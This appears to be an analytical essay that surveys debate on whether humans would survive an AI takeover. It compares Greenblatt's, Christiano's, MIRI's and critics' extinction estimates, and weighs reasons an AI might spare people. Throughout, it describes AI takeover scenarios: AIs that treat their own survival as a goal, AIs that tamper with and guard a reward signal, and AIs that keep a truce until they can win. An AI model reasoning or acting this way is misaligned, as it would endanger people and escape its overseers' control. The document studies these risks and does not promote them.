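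In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom suggested that people who still controlled an AI's values could, as a compromise, set aside the Milky Way for humans and other animals and let the AI turn the rest of the accessible universe into hedonium. By Ord's count, this would keep about one galaxy in 20 billion. But an AI that already cared only about the total amount of pleasure would have no reason to accept even this small loss.

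Häggström also considers possibilities between the orthogonality thesis and the Moral Realism Tall Order. An AI's final goal might change as the AI reflects, until it settles. Under the orthogonality thesis it could settle on almost any goal, whereas under the Moral Realism Tall Order it would always settle on the one true morality. There might instead be a moderate number of goals it could settle on, only some of them good for humans. Developers would then need to start the AI with a goal close to one of the good ones.

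### How many goals are "many"?

There are infinitely many possible goals, so we can't find the proportion that favour humanity's survival by counting. The number also depends on how we divide goals up. We could count making paperclips as one goal, or as a thousand goals that each specify a different length of wire. To say that "many" or "most" goals favour survival, we need to decide how likely each one is.

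In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow considers what we could predict if we knew almost nothing about an AI's goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires are random. Each way the world could turn out gets a number for how well it would satisfy her. We expect the same number on average for every world, think it equally likely to be above or below that average by any given amount, and can't use the number for one world to predict the number for another.

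Gallow proves that in any one-off decision, Sia is then as likely to prefer option A to option B as the reverse. If she can only spare humanity or destroy it, she has a 50% chance of choosing each. If she has three options, such as leaving people free, ruling them or killing them, she has at least a 25% chance of choosing each, provided that no two options can lead to exactly the same world. So on this way of weighting goals, it can't be true that nearly all of them favour humanity's survival, or that nearly all favour its destruction.

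Gallow does find that, at least in many decisions, random desires would make Sia more likely to choose acts whose results are less uncertain, to keep her present desires, and to choose acts that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards self-preservation. For example, suppose she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and choose again if she survives. She is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

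Gallow's doubts apply at least as strongly to the idea that most AIs would want to preserve humans. An agent can usually do more for its future goals if it still exists, whereas humans are useful to it only in some circumstances. Gallow also distinguishes what is worth having from what is worth pursuing, as Thorstad does for power. An AI might benefit from living humans and still decide that keeping them alive isn't worth the delay and risk.

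But his results also weaken the case for extinction. Gallow finds it unclear whether any of the three tendencies would make Sia more likely to eliminate humans. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of an attack might not be, since it would depend on how people responded. Humans might also threaten her desires in some ways and help satisfy them in others.

Killing everyone is irreversible, so the tendency to choose acts that allow more choices later gives some support to Turchin's argument for waiting. Suppose Sia can kill everyone on any one of ten days or never do it, and is equally likely to choose each of these 11 plans. The chance that Sia spares humanity on the first day is then 10 in 11, but the chance that it never kills everyone is only 1 in 11.

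This example also shows how artificial random desires are. If we divided the ten days into hours, there would be 240 plans to kill everyone and still only one to spare them. In the calculation, Sia's opinion of a massacre at noon is unrelated to her opinion of one an hour later. With ordinary goals, the values of different outcomes are related. A paperclip maximiser, for instance, is indifferent between any two worlds with the same number of paperclips.

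Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence, though he also starts from ignorance about an agent's goals. He concludes that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that we often need to know an agent's goals to tell which option gives it more power. Predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. This is a problem for the shared-interest thesis, because such agents have the least need to bargain with humans. However, an AI could have absolute power over people without killing them, so Tarsney's conclusion gives more reason to worry about human self-government than about survival.

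Another approach is to argue about each goal separately, as *The Veto Variable* does about the human power to override an AI. Defenders of the shared-interest thesis can similarly argue that war wastes resources whatever an AI wants to do with them. But Clark concedes that if we know which way a reason pushes but not how strongly, we have identified an incentive and still can't predict what an AI will do. This also applies to reasons for sparing humans.

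### Goals that training might produce

Random desires may be a poor guide to AIs that humans have trained. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, criticises a model by Krakovna and Kramar in which an AI is equally likely to learn any goal that would have given the best possible results in training. Suppose an AI has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes but has never encountered an albino snake. In this model, it is no more likely to leave the albino snake alone than to steal it. Thorstad says that AIs learn general features, such as what counts as theft, and can recognise them in unfamiliar cases.

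To see how much the weighting matters, suppose there are 100 possible goals and ten of them involve people. If all 100 are equally likely, an AI has a 10% chance of having a goal that involves people. If training makes each of those ten goals 20 times as likely as each of the other 90, the chance rises to 69%.

Thorstad also observes that many final goals would be "greatly hindered by existential catastrophe". For example, an AI that wants to please customers needs customers. An AI may have many final goals, so predicting what it will do requires knowing what they are and how much weight each has.

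This is a good reason not to treat paperclip maximisers as typical, but it doesn't show that most AIs would need humans. An AI calculating pi wouldn't, for example. An AI might also learn a goal that only resembled the intended one during training, such as getting high ratings instead of pleasing customers, and it could give itself high ratings after everyone was dead. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* notes that known cases of AIs learning the wrong goal are far milder than this. But a slightly wrong goal could have much worse results if a superintelligence pursued it.

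### Which reasons work for which goals

The table below compares seven kinds of goal. "Usefulness" covers human labour and information, and "outside reward" covers simulators, aliens and distant civilisations. Except in the last two rows, the AI doesn't care about humans for their own sake.

| Goal | Cost of sparing humans | Usefulness | Avoiding a war | Rule among AIs | Outside reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
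| **Unlimited production** | Tiny if the AI is patient | Fails once machines and scans do better | Fails once victory is cheap and certain | Fails without rivals | Fails if payment is too unlikely |
| **A bounded task** | Small unless the task uses up Earth | Fails once the task is done | Strong, since war could ruin the task | Weak, since the AI has little to protect | Weak, since the AI wants little more |
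| **The AI's own survival** | Mainly the danger from humans | Fails once the AI can maintain itself | Fails if peace is more dangerous | Strong if there are rivals | Strong if the payer can offer safety |
| **Protecting a reward signal** | Mainly the danger from humans | Fails once the AI can maintain itself | Fails if peace is more dangerous | Strong if there are rivals | Fails if the payer can't affect the signal |
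| **Impatient goals** | High if it causes delay | Fails if theft pays sooner | Fails if the AI can win quickly | Weak, since protection comes later | Weak, since payment comes later |
| **Goals about humans** | Depends on which humans it wants | Strong, but perhaps for only a few people | Strong if war would kill people it wants | Adds little | Adds little |
| **Hostile goals** | High, since survival is itself a loss | Fails once the AI is independent | Fails once the AI can win | Fails if the rule excludes humans | Fails unless it also wants something else |

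The costs in the table depend on what the AI wants. Gallow warns against assuming that they will be low for a superintelligence, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want. One of his examples is an AI that wants to reshape the Earth into a tetrahedron. A patient paperclip maximiser would lose very little by leaving Earth alone, but the tetrahedron AI would fail completely at its goal.

Many bounded tasks are much safer. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. She doesn't need the atoms in your body, and taking them would delay the milk. An AI like this doesn't need a reason to preserve humanity, because people will survive if it does its job and stops. The danger is an AI whose goal is to be as sure as possible that it has finished. It could keep checking the milk forever and use more and more resources to protect it.

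Some AIs might have their own survival as a final goal and not just a means. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), someone who would be happy for AIs to replace humanity might give an AI this goal on purpose, and so might a well-meaning person who wanted to interact with something more human-like. Such an AI might not mind reaching fewer galaxies, but it would mind even a small, lasting danger from humans. A one-in-a-million risk of destruction each year adds up to about 63% over a million years. To be safe without killing people, the AI would have to keep reducing the risk or go somewhere humans couldn't reach.

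An AI that protects a reward signal would reason in much the same way. Miller and colleagues describe an AI that tracks its progress with a number in its memory and then discovers it can raise the number directly. They say we would have been wrong about its final goal, which was to raise the number all along. If the number has a maximum, the AI could reach it at once and would need more resources only to guard its memory. Humans could offer to leave the machine running, but the AI would have to trust them never to reset it.

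An impatient AI gives little weight to future trade or rewards, but it also gives little weight to the gains from a slow conquest. If its discount factor is 0.5 per year and a takeover would take ten years, anything it gains at the end is worth about a thousandth of the same gain now. It might therefore leave people alone because defeating them would take too long. If it could win in a week, its impatience would no longer be a reason to leave them alone.

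Goals about humans include caring about them, but also studying them or beating them at games. If the goal of Müller and Cannon's program were to win at Go against human players, killing everyone would leave it no opponents. But one captive opponent might be enough, and a population the program had bred to play badly might suit its goal better.

An AI with a hostile goal might trade with people or keep a truce while it was weak, but it would attack once it could win. If it also wanted something else, an outsider could persuade it to spare humanity by offering enough of that. An AI that wanted humans to suffer would have a very strong reason to keep them alive, though its victims might well prefer extinction.

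## How likely is it that humans would survive an AI takeover?

To estimate the odds of survival, we need to know which reasons for keeping humans alive apply to which goals, and how likely an AI that takes over is to have each kind of goal. Nobody has observed such an AI, so the numbers people offer are guesses. But when someone splits a guess into parts, critics can say which part they think is wrong.

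People are also guessing at different probabilities. Some estimate the chance of extinction if AIs take over, while others estimate the chance of extinction overall, which depends on how likely a takeover is. Someone who thinks a takeover has a 20% chance of happening, and would kill everyone half the time, should put the first probability at 50% and the second at 10%, leaving aside other ways AI could cause extinction.

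### Greenblatt's estimate in parts

Greenblatt's 2025 notes for Redwood Research contain the most detailed estimate of the first kind. If misaligned AIs take over, he expects about half of all living people to die, and he puts the chance of literal extinction at around 25%. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

His numbers depend on his definitions. He defines extinction as every human being dead within 300 years because of the takeover. He counts people as dead if an AI turns them into someone extremely different without their informed consent. He doesn't count it as extinction if humanity makes an informed choice to stop existing.

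Greenblatt starts with industrial expansion, which he thinks would kill everyone unless the AI had some motive to prevent this. He gives an 85% chance that it has at least a slight motive, either because it cares about people or because someone else would reward it. A slight motive could still fail if, for instance, the AI were impatient or racing against rivals, and he puts the chance of that at 20%. The chance that a motive exists and is sufficient is then:

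0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He also sees perhaps a 30% chance that the AI has a much larger motive, which would overcome most of these obstacles. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15% and raises the result to 0.85 × 0.85, or about 72%. Some AIs may not want rapid industrial growth, which improves the odds slightly. He concludes that industry has about a 25% chance of killing a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance of killing everyone.

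He then adds two other dangers. The AI might actively want people dead, or want to alter them so much that it amounts to killing them. He gives this an 8% chance of causing mass death and a 4% chance of causing extinction. The takeover itself might also be violent. If industry doesn't cause extinction, he expects the takeover to kill about 25% of people on average, with a 5% chance that it kills everyone. If these dangers never overlap, the total chance of extinction is:

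15% + 4% + (85% × 5%) ≈ 23%

Greenblatt rounds this to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings expected deaths to about 50%. He doesn't show how he got the 35%, but his other figures give a similar number. They imply that, in cases without extinction, industry kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover about 21%. If the two risks are independent, the combined death toll is about 34%.

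The estimate depends most on the 85% figure. One reader of the notes put this figure at 10–15% at most. That reader gave about 1% to an AI that cares about people, 1% to deals with human survivors elsewhere and 5–10% to trade with aliens. If we replace 85% with 12%, the chance that a motive protects people from industry falls from 72% to 10%.

In the comments on the Redwood Research notes, another reader argued that Greenblatt had the 20% backwards, because slight preferences normally lose to stronger ones. If slight motives failed 80% of the time, the chance of protection would be 17%. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to spend between a billionth and a trillionth of all resources on people, so an AI with a weaker preference doesn't count. This answers the objection to the 20%, but it makes the 85% harder to defend, since training now has to produce a more specific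 kind of concern.

Greenblatt, who had put the chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity at about 25%, later became somewhat less optimistic. He put the chance that it kills more than half of humanity at 35%, and the chance of something effectively like extinction at 25%. In an earlier comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he had put the chance that the AI kills over 99% of people at 50%, which he later revised to 20%. With revisions this large, a difference of five points between two estimates means very little.

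People also disagree about how many people a takeover would kill. Greenblatt observes that human coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and that killing many people early could provoke a stronger response. Commenters reply that coup leaders usually want a population to rule and countries to trade with, while an AI might want neither. One suggests that an AI could start a nuclear war if it had enough robots and factories left to rebuild. Greenblatt asks whether killing 90% of people would improve the AI's chances much more than killing 30%. If it wouldn't, even a ruthless AI would have little reason to kill the additional 60% during the takeover.

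### Where the estimates disagree

The table below keeps the two kinds of estimate apart. The critic is a LessWrong user who wrote a response to Greenblatt's notes.

| Estimate | What it assumes | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| **Greenblatt:** extinction | AIs take over | 25% |
| **Greenblatt:** average share of people who die | AIs take over | 50% |
| **Christiano:** billions of people die | AIs take over | About 50% |
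| **The critic:** average share of people who die | AIs take over | 89% |
| **The critic:** extinction, or a tiny remnant in a kind of zoo | No takeover assumed | 29% |
| **Christiano:** most people die because of a takeover | No takeover assumed | 11% |
| **MIRI's leadership:** extinction | Governments don't intervene aggressively | Over 90% |

MIRI's estimate that extinction is more than 90% likely doesn't assume a takeover. But if AI can wipe out humanity only by taking over, the estimate implies that a takeover is more than 90% likely and that it would have a more than 90% chance of causing extinction. Greenblatt puts the chance that a takeover would cause extinction at 25%.

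Yet Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that an all-powerful AI with no motive to spare people would kill everyone. He also accepts the argument in MIRI's essay on sunlight that an AI would not spare people just because doing so took few resources. He disagrees with them about how likely an AI is to have a motive to spare people, and whether that motive would still protect actual people once the AI became superintelligent. Soares told Clearer Thinking that small deviations in a weak AI's behaviour during training can become very large when the AI is smarter.

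Soares, who posts on LessWrong as So8res, gave Greenblatt a similar answer, that an AI's slight concern for humans would probably become distorted. He also thinks keeping backups of humans to sell to aliens is too specific an outcome to deserve a probability above 50%. Part of their disagreement is about what counts as death. Soares says the concept of death becomes unclear if an AI sells several copies of you, or if you only start running in an alien zoo billions of years later. Greenblatt doesn't count being uploaded as death if you would accept it on reflection. The two could therefore expect the same events but predict different numbers of deaths.

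Christiano's 50% and Greenblatt's 50% measure different things. If there were a 50% chance that four billion of the world's eight billion people died, and otherwise nobody did, the average share of people killed would be only 25%. The two disagree mainly about the cause. Christiano thinks conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die, whereas Greenblatt attributes more than half of his expected deaths to industrial expansion. Christiano also disagrees with Soares about whether messy training would leave an AI with slight concern for people, and about whether one AI would win too quickly for a long conflict to occur.

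The critic disputes Greenblatt's middle cases, in which many people die and many survive. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, so the AI would either lose early or exterminate them to end the threat. Societies also tend to cope with a disaster until their hospitals, armies or power grids fail, and then far more people die at once. The critic compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill an intermediate share.

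If partial catastrophes were impossible, an average death toll of 50% would mean a 50% chance of extinction instead of 25%. But an AI that wanted some people alive could try to keep them alive, whereas nobody chooses how many people die in a crash. Resistance also matters less once the AI has effectively all power, which is the situation Greenblatt considers.

The critic's 89% also depends on the unstated assumption that AI doesn't take over in any future where it kills fewer than 1% of people. The critic gives a 29% chance of near-total or total extinction, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. If we take the middle group's average as half, the first two groups add up to 33 percentage points of expected deaths, and dividing this by their combined probability of 37% gives 89%. If a fifth of the futures in the 63% group were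 takeovers, the average share of people killed in a takeover would fall to about 67%.

Christiano has put the chance of an AI takeover at 22% and the chance that most people die because of one at 11%, which implies about a 50% chance that a takeover would kill most people. He says such numbers should be treated as having half a significant figure, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

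### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne sort the ways humanity could avoid destruction by AI over the next few thousand years into four types. In a technical plateau, scientific barriers prevent anyone from building extremely powerful AIs. In a cultural plateau, humanity bans research that would lead to them. In an alignment story, extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity. In an oversight story, some AIs have the goal of destroying humanity, but people reliably detect and disable them.

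The shared-interest thesis is a form of the alignment story. "Alignment" here means only that destroying humanity wouldn't promote the AI's goals, whether or not the AI wants what its developers intended. Cappelen and colleagues call this "AI indifference", which differs from the sense used earlier, in which an indifferent AI could have strong instrumental reasons to kill everyone. In the version of the story that best fits a takeover, AIs seize the Earth and leave people to live in something like a wildlife refuge.

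Some of the earlier arguments are close to the border between oversight and alignment. Cappelen and colleagues treat rescue by a simulator or aliens as a special case of oversight. But a simulator who rewards an AI for sparing us works through the AI's goals, so Matolcsi's plan belongs under alignment. Cappelen and colleagues also put misaligned AIs locked in a stable conflict under oversight, whereas AIs that spared humans to protect their own property would belong under alignment.

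One way to estimate the chance of destruction is to multiply the chances that each of the four survival stories fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. If each story has a 50% chance of success, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 10% chance, it is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, and if each has a 90% chance, it is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%.

Greenblatt's 25% chance of extinction assumes that misaligned AIs have already taken over, so it makes more sense to multiply it by the chance of a takeover. With Christiano's 22%, the result is a 5.5% chance of extinction through takeover. Greenblatt's 75% chance of avoiding extinction can't be used as the chance that alignment succeeds, because alignment also includes AIs that serve people well and never seize power. The 5.5% can't be compared directly with Cappelen and colleagues' chance of destruction either, because they also count near-extinction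 and the loss of human autonomy as destruction.

Even if a powerful AI left for other stars without harming anyone, humans might not remain safe. The laboratories would try again to build an AI they could use, and the next one might not be so harmless. An AI that stayed in charge of Earth could prevent this, but humans would then no longer govern themselves.

Svarc (2025), in *Defending Alignment*, objects that Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne haven't shown that powerful AIs would enter destructive conflict with humanity. Countries often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues reply that peace between countries depends partly on deterrence, which requires some balance of power, and humans might be unable to deter a much stronger AI. This seriously weakens the comparison after a takeover, when humans would have little left to threaten an AI with.

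Dung points out that the four stories may not cover every way to survive, so the calculation gives an upper limit on the risk. His example is a world with many superintelligences, in which aligned AIs restrain misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues accept this as a fifth story. In their simple model, if half the AIs are aligned and all of them bargain peacefully, humanity keeps about half the resources. But the AIs might fight, the aligned ones might be weaker, or the misaligned ones might find it easy to kill everyone anyway.

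### Ten arguments that share a premise

With so many possible reasons to spare humanity, it is tempting to think that at least one will probably work. Suppose there are ten, each with a 10% chance of being sufficient. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sufficient is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

But suppose none of them can work unless a shared premise is true. Each still has a 10% chance overall, but the combined chance can be much lower:

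| Chance that the premise is true | Chance that each argument works if it is | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 20% | 45% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 11% | 91% | 11% |

If the arguments for sparing humanity all depend on the same premise, the chance that at least one of them works can't exceed the chance that the premise is true, however many there are. Several of them do share premises, such as that the AI is patient or that it is willing to give weight to agents it can't see. An AI that overlooks very small considerations may also ignore both a small reward for sparing humanity and its own slight concern for people.

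Greenblatt's revised figures include a 35% chance that an AI cares enough about people to keep them alive, and a 75% chance that trade would give it a reason to. If the two were independent, the chance that at least one holds would be 84%, close to his original 85%. If the AI cared only in cases where trade would also work, that chance would be 75%. He agrees that the two are correlated. For example, if humans turned out on reflection not to care about rescuing other humans, that would be evidence against both.

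His 75% estimate is also conditional on the AI caring about acausal trade and on nobody offering more for a different outcome. If there is a 60% chance that both conditions hold, trade has a 45% chance of giving the AI a reason to spare people. The chance that the AI has at least one of the two reasons is then 64% if they are independent and 45% if they overlap completely.

The case for extinction has a similar weakness. Soares's arguments that an indifferent AI would kill everyone all assume that it has no sufficient reason to spare people, so adding more such arguments doesn't make that assumption more likely to be true.

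### Alive but not in charge

Humans could survive a takeover and still have a bad future. On Greenblatt's figures, nobody survives in 25 out of 100 hypothetical takeovers, and about a third of people die on average in the other 75. AIs hold effectively all power in all 100. Humans could govern themselves again only if the AIs gave power back, and Clark argued that an AI could care about people's welfare without ever doing so.

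Cappelen and colleagues distinguish two ways of living under AI rule. If humans lose only political control, they may still make most of the decisions in their personal lives. If they also lose their autonomy, they can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny. Cappelen and colleagues count only the first as survival, so humans whom an AI kept in something like a wildlife refuge wouldn't always qualify.

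Greenblatt thinks that giving humans a whole star after a few decades would use less than one part in 10²⁰ of the resources a patient AI could eventually have. Survivors of a takeover could therefore be far richer than people are today, while having almost no share of those resources and no say in the future.

In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), Kate Vredenburgh raises the possibility that humans survive for a long time with very low wellbeing. Cappelen and colleagues doubt this is likely, because an AI that took enough resources to reduce humans to bare subsistence would probably take the rest and cause extinction. But this reply doesn't account for AIs that have a reason to keep people alive but none to make them happy. An AI that expected aliens to pay for living humans in any condition might provide only enough to keep them alive.

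Christiano estimates a 20% chance that most people die, from a takeover or any other cause, within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He estimates a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly ruins its future in the same period. The 46% includes takeovers that most people survive, permanent dystopias and unwise commitments. By these estimates, most people are still alive in more than half of the ruined futures.

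This is partly why Greenblatt, Christiano and Soares all say that the exact chance of extinction barely affects how much they worry about AI. Soares cares mainly about what happens to the wider universe, which he thinks a rogue superintelligence would ruin even if it kept people as something like zoo animals. But a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. For those people, the difference between a 25% and a 90% chance of extinction after a takeover is very important, and warnings of near-certain death need to be accurate. Soares replied that many people who say they care mainly about themselves and their loved ones would probably realise on reflection that they were mistaken.
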